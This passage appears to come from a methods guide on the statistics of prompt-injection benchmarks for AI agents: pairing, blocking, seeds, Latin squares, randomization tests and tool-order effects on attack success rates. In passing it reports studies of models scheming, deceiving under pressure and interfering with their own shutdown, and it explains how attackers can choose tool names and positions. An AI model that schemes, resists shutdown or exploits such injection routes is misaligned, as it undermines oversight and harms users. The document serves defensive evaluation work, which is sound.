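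The researchers had adjusted the environments until misbehavior appeared, since they typically saw none at first. Some models also wrote that they were probably being tested. The effect sizes may therefore differ in ordinary use.

Changes to the content of a scenario can have much larger effects. In a 2026 summary of tests for scheming, Elstner reports that removing a single tool cut one scheming rate from 59% to single digits. In *DecepEval* (2026), inducements to deceive raised the rate of deception in all nine models and changed their ranking. Removing a tool changes an agent's options, and adding pressure changes its situation, so neither result shows that the measurements were noisy.

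### Deciding what counts as a nuisance

Whether tool order is a nuisance depends on the claim, and Bounite and Iklassov's results for Llama-3.1-8B give a different attack success rate (ASR) for each of three claims. If the claim is about the agent in general, no order is special, and the best figure is the average over random orders, 38.1%, which they obtained with recorded shuffles called keyed orders. If the claim is about a product that always lists newly added tools last, that order is part of the product, and the figure is 29.5%. If an attacker can choose the position, the order is part of the attack, and the tester should report the worst case, 48.2%.

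If a product sorts its tools by name, an attacker who names a tool can influence its position without any access to the list. The name itself may also be part of the threat. Karamchandani and colleagues point out that the attacker in Agent Security Bench supplies the tool, and so can easily give it a harmless name. Results with the original names then understate what an attacker could achieve by about 12 to 13 points, and averaging over good and bad names would understate it too. If the benchmark's author instead chose the names for convenience and the claim doesn't depend on them, the same difference measures how much the score depends on that choice.

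Some material should not be shuffled because its order affects its meaning. If a landlord writes that an inspection is on Tuesday and then corrects it to Thursday, swapping the two emails changes the right answer. For this reason, Bounite and Iklassov do not shuffle conversation turns or running text.

Paraphrases are harder, because two texts rarely mean exactly the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Removing white space clearly meets these conditions. Chen and colleagues' instruction to answer with a tool call is a borderline case. The scorer already required a tool call, but the original request did not include this requirement, so the added instruction may help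 a model that would otherwise have replied in prose.

Even short tool names are hard to paraphrase. Karamchandani and colleagues tried to replace 32 threatening tool names with neutral ones that matched them in form. They found matches for 30, but only 10 passed a blind check of whether the new name still described the same function, and they dropped that experiment. They had not run this check on the names in their main experiment, so part of the 12 to 13 points may come from tools that seemed to do something different, and not only from the missing threat. This matters little for a claim about attackers, who are free to disguise a tool, but more for a claim that the benchmark's score depends on mere wording.

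A paraphrase can also remove an ambiguity that produced the behavior. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined an experiment in which models had interfered with their own shutdown, and found that clearer instructions eliminated the interference in that setting. The original wording did not test whether models disobey a clear order to allow shutdown. Averaging results from the two versions would mix a test of obedience with a test of how models resolve conflicting instructions. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour* similarly concludes that ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for misbehavior that stops when the instructions are clarified.

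The tester should decide which versions count as equivalent before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the tester could dismiss any unwelcome result as a change of task. Different scores alone don't show that two versions differ in meaning, because a model may respond to differences that no person would consider relevant. For the office assistant, people who have not seen the results could read each version of the landlord request and say which actions would be correct and which would be violations. The tester can average the results for versions with the same answers and should report the others separately.

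## Blocking and pairing

In a prompt injection test, some planted instructions fool almost every agent and others fool none. If a tester gives two agents different test cases, the difference between their results depends partly on which cases each agent happened to get. If both agents get the same cases, each case is a block of two runs, and its difficulty affects both agents.

### Why blocking reduces the error

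In a randomized block design, every treatment occurs equally often in every block, and the experimenter randomizes the order of the runs within each block. NIST suggests thinking of the design as a collection of small randomized experiments, one per block. If each of 200 test cases is a block and two agents each run once per case, the design consists of 200 such experiments and 400 runs.

Let A and B be the two agents' scores on the same case, with 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. Write a and b for the amounts by which the scores differ from their averages. The variance of the difference is the average of (a − b)², which equals the average of a² + b² − 2ab. The averages of a² and b² are the two variances, and the average of ab is the covariance. Therefore

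Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If each agent gets separate cases, the covariance between their scores is zero, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Using the same cases for both agents reduces that variance when attacks that work on one agent also tend to work on the other, because the covariance is then positive. If both agents' scores have variance V and correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2V(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves it compared with separate cases.

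Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this analysis to language model evaluations and recommended it for any comparison of two models on the same questions. (A numerical example in the paper gives a one-third reduction in variance for a correlation of 0.5. This is an arithmetic error. The reduction is one half, since 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.) Miller also explains that the covariance comes from the agents' success probabilities. An agent's score on a case is its success probability on that case plus the luck of the particular run, and the luck is independent for the two agents. Pairing by case therefore helps to the extent that the agents find the same cases easy or hard.

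### Two agents facing the same 200 attacks

In an invented example, two office assistants, agents A and B, face the same 200 attacks. Sixty attacks succeed against A and 50 against B, including 40 that succeed against both.

| | Succeeds against B | Fails against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds against A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Fails against A | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The ASRs are 30% and 25%. A tester who treats the results as two separate samples calculates a standard error of

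√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) = 4.5 percentage points

for the 5-point difference. But the covariance is the share of cases in which both attacks succeeded minus the product of the two ASRs, 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.125. The variance of the difference on a single case is then 0.21 + 0.1875 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.1475, and the standard error is √(0.1475/200), or 2.7 points. To reach the same precision with separate samples, the tester would need about 540 cases for each agent.

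Even so, the result remains uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference, about −0.3 to +10.3 points, just includes zero. For pass-or-fail results on shared cases, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the discordant cases, where the attack succeeded against one agent and failed against the other. If the agents are equally vulnerable, each discordant case is like a coin toss, and the chance of 20 or more heads in 30 tosses is 4.9%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives an exact p-value of about 0.10.

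The 170 cases on which the agents agree do not affect this p-value. If a tester added 1,000 attacks that never succeed against either agent, the difference in ASR would shrink to less than one point, but the p-value would stay at 0.10. Adding attacks that sometimes succeed is a better way to get a clear answer. If the true difference is 5 points and the overlap stays the same, about 460 paired cases give an 80% chance of a significant result. With separate samples, the tester would need about 1,250 cases per agent for the same chance.

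The totals alone are not enough for this analysis, because the same 60 and 50 successes can overlap in different ways.

| Cases in which both attacks succeed | Only against A | Only against B | Standard error (points) | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 5.2 | 0.39 |
| 15 (expected if unrelated) | 45 | 35 | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.002 |

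If a developer publishes only an agent's ASR, others cannot make a paired comparison with that agent. Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. Publishing the verdict for every case is even more useful, because it also allows paired comparisons with future agents.

### Rerun noise within pairs

Pairing by case removes differences in difficulty but not random variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both sources of variation for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired variance Var(A − B) was close to the variance of a single model's scores, so pairing removed roughly half the variance expected from separate samples. In the office example, this rule of thumb gives a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points, while the actual value is 2.7. Wang's data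 all come from tests of correctness, so testers should check the rule before relying on it for attack success rates.

At ordinary sampling temperatures, the remaining variance in Wang's data came more from variation in a model's answers to the same question than from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the variance from the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them needs a lead of about 11 percentage points to be significantly better in an unpaired comparison. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

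Suppose identical reruns of either assistant disagree on 10% of the cases. By the earlier formula, with one run of each assistant, rerun noise adds 0.10/400 + 0.10/400 = 0.0005 to the variance of the difference. That is about two thirds of the total variance of 0.00074, which corresponds to a standard error of 2.7 points. Running each assistant four times on every case would lower the standard error to 1.9 points. Further runs could not bring it below 1.5 points, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of cases.

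A single lucky run can also create an apparent lead in a paired comparison. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on the same five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. One configuration led by an average of 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 difference on one task. After three runs per configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the average lead was 0.0035. The 95% interval, from −0.0005 to 0.0074, included zero.

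### Pairs that do not match

The subtraction works only if both agents received the same case. Jarmak had to abandon one planned comparison because the agent received a modified code repository in one arm and the original in the other, so tasks with the same name were actually different. The same would happen if the email filter deleted part of the landlord's message along with the planted instruction, leaving the defended agent with a different task.

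The tester also has to form the pairs before seeing the results. If each agent has three runs on a case, nothing links agent A's first run to agent B's first run unless they shared a server or a time slot. A tester who tries several pairings can choose the one that gives the smallest error. The safe method is to average each agent's runs on a case and take one difference per case.

Pairing units that have nothing in common reduces precision a little, because a paired analysis has fewer degrees of freedom for estimating its error. With five pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 2.31 for two separate groups of five. With 200 pairs, the loss is negligible.

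A negative correlation is worse, since the covariance term then increases the variance. This could happen if the tester runs both agents at the same time on a machine with too little memory for two. When one agent gets more memory, the other gets less, so their scores move in opposite directions. Running the agents one after the other, in random order, keeps the conditions shared and stops them from competing for memory.

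### Shared seeds

Evaluators can also pair runs by random seed, in the hope that if agents A and B both run with seed 17, chance will affect them in the same way. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) tested this old simulation technique on a simulated economy. A government learns to set taxes for 100 households, either with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Sharma ran both versions with the same 22 seeds, and their outcomes had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 across seeds.

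When the two versions have equal variances, r paired runs give the same precision as r/(1 − ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, Sharma's 44 runs therefore give the same precision as 440 independent runs. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis treated the runs as independent. Sharma notes that pairing doesn't improve precision when the correlation is zero and reduces it when the correlation is negative.

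In this simulator, the seed fixes the starting point of the learning process and every later random event. Sharma suggests that it largely determines which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, with or without the basic income. A language model's sampling seed has much less influence, because once two agents have written different words, the same random numbers apply to different choices.

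Pairing by seed can fail to improve precision even when the seeds control a whole training process. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two small neural networks, one with a memory and one without, to find a ball in a grid world, using the same 30 training seeds for both. The network with memory succeeded 25.1 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of 20.8 to 29.5, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. The standard deviations across seeds were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so an unpaired analysis would give a standard error of √((8.7² + 8.2²)/30), also about 2.2 points, which means pairing gained essentially no precision.

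Sharing the test maps helped far more, because the maps varied greatly in difficulty. On one fixed set of maps, 21 seeds would be enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points. Estimating it as precisely for new maps would take 178 seeds, because their difficulty does not cancel.

Sharing random numbers works better for language models that are nearly alike. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used a sampler that draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two models that receive the same random numbers and assign similar probabilities will usually pick the same token.

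On multiple-choice questions in computer science, this method needed 40% fewer samples than independent sampling to compare two small Llama models with the same accuracy. The saving reached 75% for sufficiently similar models. For very different models, the correlation was essentially zero and the method saved no samples. It also requires a common token vocabulary and access to the token probabilities, which rules out most hosted agents.

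An agent with a new filter may be close enough to the original for shared random numbers to help in the early steps. The benefit probably fades over a long run as the two agents begin to read different tool results. A pilot can test whether sharing seeds helps by comparing the correlation between the two agents' runs with and without a shared seed.

Without shared randomness, random variation should be independent across reruns. Chen and colleagues check this using ten reruns of each of three models. If run totals are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two totals should be √2 times that of a single total. The measured values were 0.95, 0.91 and 1.00 times this prediction, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the reruns are nearly independent.

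The conclusion is plausible, but these ratios are very weak evidence for it. For any ten numbers, the average squared difference over all 45 pairs is exactly twice their variance, whether or not the numbers are related. A ratio near 1 is therefore almost guaranteed when all the pairs come from the same ten runs. The published figures for the smallest model match this calculation exactly, and they depend on one case that changed in one run.

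The same data also show why testers should pair by case and not by run number. Case-by-case results from two reruns of one model had a correlation of at least 0.96, because the same cases are hard every time. That correlation does not show whether the totals of two runs rise and fall together, so it gives no reason to pair by run number.

### Latin squares for two nuisance factors

Suppose a tester wants to compare four agents on four servers over four days. Running every agent on every server every day takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 batches of test cases. *Latin Squares for two blocking variables*, a chapter of online course notes, gives the same count for four fuel additives, four cars and four drivers. A Latin square needs only 16 batches, because each agent runs once each day and once on each server.

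| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Day 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Day 3 | D | A | B | C |
| Day 4 | C | D | A | B |

If the effects simply add up, the ASR in each batch is

Y = μ + agent effect + day effect + server effect + random error

Each agent's average over its four batches includes every day effect once and every server effect once, so these effects cancel when the tester subtracts one average from another. In this particular square, each agent also follows each of the others exactly once across the four servers, so leftover files from one agent do not always affect the same successor. The tester should randomly assign agents to letters and servers to columns.

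The smaller design assumes that days and servers do not interact. Suppose an update on day 3 reaches only server 4 and lowers the ASR there by 12 points for any agent. Only agent C runs on that server that day, so its average falls by 3 points and it looks safer than it is. In the full design with 64 batches, all four agents would have run there on day 3, so the drop would not have affected the comparison between them.

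The tester has little chance of noticing the problem from this square. Its 16 results are used to estimate the overall mean, three differences between agents, three between days and three between servers, which leaves six degrees of freedom for estimating the error. According to a guide from the University of Southampton, a Latin square without replication provides no test for interactions with the blocks, so the experimenter has to assume that they are negligible. This assumption is risky for hosted agents because providers often install updates on some machines before others. Running a second square with a new arrangement the following week would make one unusual batch easier to spot.

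### Incomplete blocks

Sometimes a block is too small for all the agents. Suppose a tester has three agents, A, B and C, but has time to evaluate only two per night. The tester can run A and B on the first night, B and C on the second, and A and C on the third. Every agent runs twice, and every pair shares one night. This is a balanced incomplete block design, one of the standard layouts in the University of New Mexico's *Basic experimental designs*.

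| | ASR of A | ASR of B | ASR of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | 30% | 25% | – |
| Night 2 | – | 38% | 34% |
| Night 3 | 22% | – | 16% |

On the one night A and B shared, A's ASR was 5 points higher than B's. Agent C provides an indirect comparison. A was 6 points above C on night 3, and B was 4 points above C on night 2, which puts A 2 points above B. B's simple average is nevertheless 5.5 points higher than A's (31.5% versus 26%), because attacks succeeded more often on night 2, when B ran and A did not.

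The indirect comparison has twice the variance of the direct one because it uses four results instead of two, so it gets half the weight. The combined estimate is (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 2 = 4 points, with A the more vulnerable agent, which reverses the ranking found before correcting for the nights.

The same method works for larger groups. Seven agents fit into seven nights with three agents per night, and every pair still meets exactly once. In general, if v agents are run in balanced blocks of k, with r runs per agent, each pair meets r(k − 1)/(v − 1) times, so this must be a whole number. In this example, it is 3 × 2/6 = 1. The design is somewhat less precise than one with complete blocks, because part of the information comes from indirect comparisons.

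### Split-plot designs

Some factors are slow or expensive to change. In farming, a researcher may have to irrigate a whole field the same way but can spread different fertilizers on parts of it. Fisher's solution was to randomly assign irrigation methods to fields, then fertilizers to the parts of each field. Statisticians call this a split-plot design, with the fields as whole plots and their parts as split plots.

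In an agent evaluation, the whole plot might be one start of a server or one build of a complicated environment. Suppose a tester wants to compare two versions of the serving software, and also to compare runs with the email filter on and off. Changing the software requires restarting the server, but the tester can switch the filter between runs. The tester starts the server six times, three with each version, in random order. After each start, the agent makes 400 runs, half with the filter on.

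Jones and Nachtsheim (2009), in *Split-Plot Designs*, compare the cost of resetting a slow factor before every run with the cost of resetting it only w times. If each reset costs C₁ and each run costs C₂, then n runs cost n(C₁ + C₂) in the first case and wC₁ + nC₂ in the second. For 2,400 one-minute runs and 20-minute resets, resetting only six times cuts the total time from 35 days to 42 hours.

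The analysis must allow for two kinds of random error. One belongs to each start of the server and affects all 400 runs that follow. Bounite and Iklassov found how large it can be when two instances of one model with identical settings disagreed on 29% of verdicts. The other belongs to the individual run. Let σ₁² be the variance between starts and σ₂² the variance between runs after the same start. With c starts per software version and m runs per start, the difference between the versions has

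variance = 2 × (σ₁²/c + σ₂²/(cm))

Suppose the ASR varies between starts with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and is about 30% on average, so that σ₂² is 0.21. With three starts per version, the standard error of the difference between the two versions is √(2 × (0.0009/3 + 0.21/1,200)), or 3.1 points. A tester who counts the 1,200 runs per version as independent replicates leaves out the first term and gets 1.9 points. More runs after the same six starts cannot reduce the true standard error below 2.4 points, but a tester who needs a smaller error can add starts.

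The filter comparison does not have this problem, because the tester compares runs with and without the filter after the same start, so the start's effect cancels. The correct standard error for the filter is therefore 1.9 points. This comparison is much more precise than the other, although both have 1,200 runs on each side.

Ignoring this structure can reverse the conclusions of an experiment. Jones and Nachtsheim discuss a test of four coatings for steel bars at three furnace temperatures. The engineers heated the furnace six times, each time with one bar of each coating inside.

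| Effect on corrosion resistance | p, treating all 24 bars as independent | p, split-plot analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.003 | 0.209 |
| Coating | 0.386 | 0.002 |
| Temperature and coating together (interaction) | 0.852 | 0.024 |

The incorrect analysis mixes the variation between heatings with the smaller variation between bars in the same heating, so its error estimate is too small for temperature, which the engineers set only six times, and too large for the coatings, which they compared within each heating. All three of its conclusions at the usual 5% level are wrong.

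Testers can create a split-plot design without meaning to. Jones and Nachtsheim warn about experiments that randomize the run order but don't reset a factor when consecutive runs use the same setting. A harness that restarts the server only when the software version changes has this problem. Runs between restarts share a server start, even though the run order is random. The harness should record an identifier for each start so that the analysis can group runs by start.

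The same mistake occurs when runs share something other than a server. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), a paper on prompt injection attacks that build up slowly, warns against counting runs of four models on three tasks as 12 independent observations. The four runs on each task share its structure, so a claim about tasks in general rests on three observations. Clustered standard errors can account for this grouping if there are enough groups (see the section on variance decomposition).

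Agents that interact also have correlated scores. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) examines simulations with eight agents in each run, where an earlier analysis had counted every agent as a separate observation. If two agents from the same run have scores with correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + 7r times what it would be for independent agents. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4, so 80 agents in ten runs are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. Adding a ninth agent to each of the ten runs would raise this to about 35, while adding an eleventh run of eight agents would raise it to about 37.

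## Randomization and tests based on it

Blocking works for nuisance factors that the tester can identify and hold constant within a pair of runs. For other factors, the tester can assign runs to treatments at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of two servers runs the office assistant with the email filter. The tester can also draw the levels of a nuisance factor at random, for example by shuffling the tool list for every test case.

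Random assignment makes a comparison fair because it keeps any server or hour from consistently favoring one agent. Choosing the levels of a nuisance factor at random, such as the order of the tools, makes the result apply more broadly because it no longer depends on a single order. If a tester assigns servers at random but sorts the tools by name, the comparison is fair but holds only for sorted lists. Shuffling the tools but always running the filter on server 2 averages over tool orders, but the tester still can't separate the filter's effect from the server's.

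### Fixed and randomized seeds

A fixed seed makes a result reproducible but doesn't show how much the result depends on the seed. Bounite and Iklassov ran Llama-3.1-8B on Agent Security Bench with five Python hash seeds, which change the tool order, and the attack success rate (ASR) had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across seeds. On their deterministic server, ten runs with one seed would all give the same ASR, which would typically be about 2 points from the average over all seeds. The average of runs with ten different seeds would typically be off by only 2.1/√10, or about 0.7 points, and the runs would be just as repeatable if the harness recorded the seeds.

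*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that the seed changed reasoning models' scores far more than expected, especially on small benchmarks. It warns that scores may show misleading advantages unless evaluators standardize the seeds. Even so, a common seed may still happen to suit one model better than another.

Research on training neural networks reached a similar conclusion earlier. The most thorough way to evaluate a training method is to repeat everything, including the search for good settings such as the learning rate. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, needed 1,070 hours for 100 such repetitions. A cheaper design, with one search followed by 100 training runs, took 21 hours. But those runs share the same settings, so their results are correlated. If each result has variance V and any two have correlation ρ,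 the average of k results has

variance = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

More runs shrink the first term but not the second, which approaches ρV. With a correlation of 0.1, even thousands of runs give an estimate no more precise than ten independent runs would. Randomizing more factors lowers the correlation.

When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the networks' initial weights, as most researchers did, 100 training runs were equivalent to at most about two full repetitions. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. This second design therefore came close to full repetition on some tasks, but not all, while using 1/51 of the compute.

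Later work addressed both the analysis and the design. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* compares algorithms using statistical models that account for the factors that were varied. AISI's study of misbehavior drew 12 features of its scenarios at random, and Bounite and Iklassov randomized tool orders.

### Fisher's randomization test

Random assignment also provides a significance test that needs no assumption about how the scores vary. If the email filter does nothing, a run labeled "with filter" would have given the same result without it, so the labels are arbitrary. The tester can calculate the difference between the agents for every possible assignment of the labels and check how unusual the observed difference is.

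In an invented example, three runs without the filter have ASRs of 29%, 31% and 33%, and three runs with it have 27%, 28% and 30%. The averages differ by 2.7 points. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six results get the label "with filter", and four of them give a difference at least this large in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4/20, or 0.20. Even if every run with the filter had a lower ASR than every run without it, the p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10, so this test can never reach the usual 5% level with three runs per agent.

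If the runs come in pairs, the labels can only swap within a pair. Swapping them reverses the sign of that pair's difference, and K pairs give 2ᴷ possible relabelings.

| Design | Possible relabelings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 runs per arm, unpaired | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 6 runs per arm, unpaired | 924 | 2/924 = 0.0022 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 8 pairs | 256 | 2/256 = 0.0078 |

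With 20 unpaired runs per arm, there are about 138 billion relabelings, too many to list. A program can instead draw B of them at random and calculate the p-value as (1 + number at least as extreme as the observed result)/(1 + B), the formula given in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability* (2025). The added 1 counts the real labeling, so the p-value can never be zero.

The randomization test is a test of Fisher's "sharp" null hypothesis, which *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) defines as the treatment leaving every outcome unchanged. A defense that helps under some tool orders and does equal harm under others has no average effect, but it violates this hypothesis. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) explains that the test is exact for the sharp hypothesis, whatever the data look like. It is not necessarily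 exact for the weaker hypothesis of no average effect.

The labels must also actually be arbitrary. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) distinguishes randomization, the physical act of assigning treatments by chance, from permutation, a step in a calculation. A program can permute the labels in any spreadsheet, whether or not they were assigned by chance. If all the undefended runs came before a model update and all the defended runs after it, the labels also separate the old model from the new one, so the calculation can give a tiny p-value even if the filter does nothing.

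Comparisons between models often have to rely on an assumption in place of random assignment, because a model's identity can't be randomly assigned. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that configure software environments, assumes that the two models' labels are interchangeable within each of its 14 families of related tasks. It reverses the sign of the difference between the models for a whole family at a time, because tasks in a family share files. Of the 16,384 possible sign patterns, 24 gave a difference at least as large as the observed one between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (p = 0.0015). For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 patterns did (p = 0.59).

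The choice of what to relabel also determines how far the result generalizes. Reversing the signs of task families addresses whether a lead would hold for other families, while relabeling runs that differ only in tool order addresses whether it would hold for the same tasks with other tool orders.

### Keyed orders

In Bounite and Iklassov's procedure, the tester declares which parts of a test case have no meaningful order, such as the tool list, and then draws a random 256-bit key. For each case, the harness combines this key with the case's identifier to make a separate key. A standard cryptographic function then computes a number that looks random for each tool from the case's key and the tool's content, and the harness lists the tools from the lowest number to the highest.

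Each case therefore gets its own shuffle, which anyone with the key can reproduce. The shuffled order no longer depends on the hash seed or on the order in which the tools arrive. A tool's name still affects its number, but nobody can predict how without the key, so capital letters in the name no longer put the attacker's tool first.

With this change, switching the hash seed from 0 to 1 changed no verdicts for any of the seven agents, whereas before it had changed between 7 and 59 of 400. For the three agents that Bounite and Iklassov tested most, the same key also gave identical verdicts on another machine four days later. The order still matters, since a new key changes about as many verdicts as a new hash seed did before. But the tester now draws the order deliberately, records it and can average results over several keys.

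In a benchmark, the tester can publish the key with the results. The key has to stay secret if someone could benefit from predicting the order, as with gates that approve an agent's actions. Bounite and Iklassov had a gate judge each proposal in three keyed orders and decide only if all three answers agreed. Two independent evaluations of the same proposal contradicted each other at most 2% of the time, compared with 3% to 47% for a single order. But the gates abstained on 5% to 65% of the proposals, depending on the model. The gate must also keep the same keys across submissions, because otherwise a requester could resubmit a blocked action until a favorable order came up.

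A comparison of runs with and without a defense should use the same keys in both arms, so that each case has the same tool order in both. Using different keys adds a chance difference between the arms. For example, undefended Llama-3.1-8B had an average ASR 1.6 points higher under the first six keys than under the next six. One defense appeared to lower the ASR by 3.2 points when the defended runs used the first six keys and the undefended runs used the next six. When both used the first six, the reduction was 4.8 points.

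### The margin test

A randomization test accounts only for orders that the tester drew at random. It does not protect against an order that somebody chose or a sorting rule that pushes most cases in the same direction. Bounite and Iklassov therefore add a worst-case test, which needs only two runs of each agent, with different seeds.

Each changed verdict moves the ASR by at most one case. The benchmark's sandwich defense repeats the user's task after every tool result. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed altered 59 of 400 verdicts without this defense and 44 with it. If every change worked against the defense, the measured effect could shift by (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points, which is the margin. Bounite and Iklassov attribute an effect to a defense only if it exceeds the margin at both seeds, and the sandwich defense's effects of −4.5 and −1.8 points are far smaller than that.

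The test covered 18 combinations of six agents and three defenses. Among the defenses, instructional prevention wraps the task in a warning, and delimiters put markers around the task. The five effects that passed the test are listed first in the table.

| Defense | Agent | Change in ASR at the two seeds (points) | Margin (points) | Attributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | Yes |
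| Instructional prevention | Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Instructional prevention | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Delimiters | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Delimiters | Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Sandwich | Qwen3-32B | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | No |
| Sandwich | Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | No |

The sandwich defense's effect on Qwen3-32B is almost certainly more than seed noise, because without the defense that agent's ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. The effect does not exceed the margin because the margin is calculated as if no changes cancel out. That assumption is pessimistic but has some basis, since sorting the tool list moved nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's changed verdicts in the same direction.

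If the margin is measured with hash seeds, the guarantee does not cover a switch to a sorted list. The two sorted orders differed on 93 of that agent's verdicts, but no two of the hash seeds that Bounite and Iklassov tried differed on more than 68. Even when only the hash seed varies, the result for instructional prevention on Llama-3.1-8B fails if the margin comes from the two undefended runs that differed most.

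A drop in ASR attributed to a defense may occur because the agent acts less often, rather than because it is more secure. With instructional prevention, the share of cases in which Mistral-Nemo-12B made any tool call fell from 94.6% to 40.8%, and 69% of the attacks the defense stopped ended without a tool call. The defense still provided some real protection, since ASR fell from 32.8% to 11.9% among cases in which the agent acted. Delimiters on Qwen3.5-9B brought no such improvement, and the agent only acted less often. On Llama-3.1-8B, instructional prevention cut success on the user's own tasks from 50.5% to 17.0%.

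### Confirming a small effect

Bounite and Iklassov averaged over keys to find out whether the small effect of the sandwich defense was real. The table gives the change in attack success rate (ASR) in percentage points.

| Defense | Agent | Six separate keys per arm | Eight shared keys | Eight fresh shared keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention | Llama-3.1-8B | −25.0 | −26.3 | – |
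| Instructional prevention | Qwen3.5-9B | −9.1 | −9.7 | – |
| Instructional prevention | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −27.1 | −27.3 | – |
| Sandwich | Llama-3.1-8B | −3.2 | −4.6 | −4.8 |
| Sandwich | Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Sandwich | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.0 | −0.1 | – |

The first two columns of results are exploratory because the researchers extended the experiment in stages. They began with four keys per arm, but the smallest p-value possible with that design, 0.029, was too large to be significant after correcting for six comparisons. They then moved to six separate keys and later to eight shared ones.

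The plan for the last column was written before any runs existed under its eight keys. The ASR of Llama-3.1-8B was lower with the sandwich defense under every key, by 3.5 to 6.0 points. Correcting for the two planned comparisons doubles the p-value from 2/256 to 0.016. Unlike instructional prevention, the sandwich defense did not work by stopping the agent from acting. In the earlier single runs, success on the user's own tasks rose from 50.5% to 54.8% with this defense.

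The results for Qwen3.5-9B show the benefit of using fresh shared keys. With separate keys, the sandwich defense seemed to raise this agent's ASR by 1.2 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.013. More than half of that increase came from a chance difference between the two sets of keys. With fresh shared keys, the increase was 0.3 points and no longer significant.

With only eight pairs, a randomization test gives coarse p-values. A paired t-test on the eight differences for Llama-3.1-8B would give a p-value below one in a million, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and eight differences are too few to establish that. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, recommends Welch's t-test as the default for comparing two versions of an agent. That test treats the two sets of runs as separate samples, so it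 would lose the benefit of shared keys.

The effect is confirmed only for one small model and the benchmark's 400 cases. A different set of attacks could give a different result, and adding more keys would not show whether it does.

### How small an effect the tests can find

Bounite and Iklassov also checked the tests on effects of known size. They took 12 keyed runs of an undefended agent, split them at random into two arms of six, and made a random set of cases fail in every run of one arm. They repeated this 2,000 times for each effect size. The table shows how often each test reported an effect for Llama-3.1-8B.

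| Planted effect (points) | Randomization test, six runs per arm | Randomization test, four runs per arm | McNemar's test, one run per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 74.5% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 65.0% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 69.2% |

The margin test never detected an effect for this agent, even when the effect was 10 points. For the steadier Mistral-Nemo-12B, the randomization test with six runs per arm detected a 1-point effect 63% of the time.

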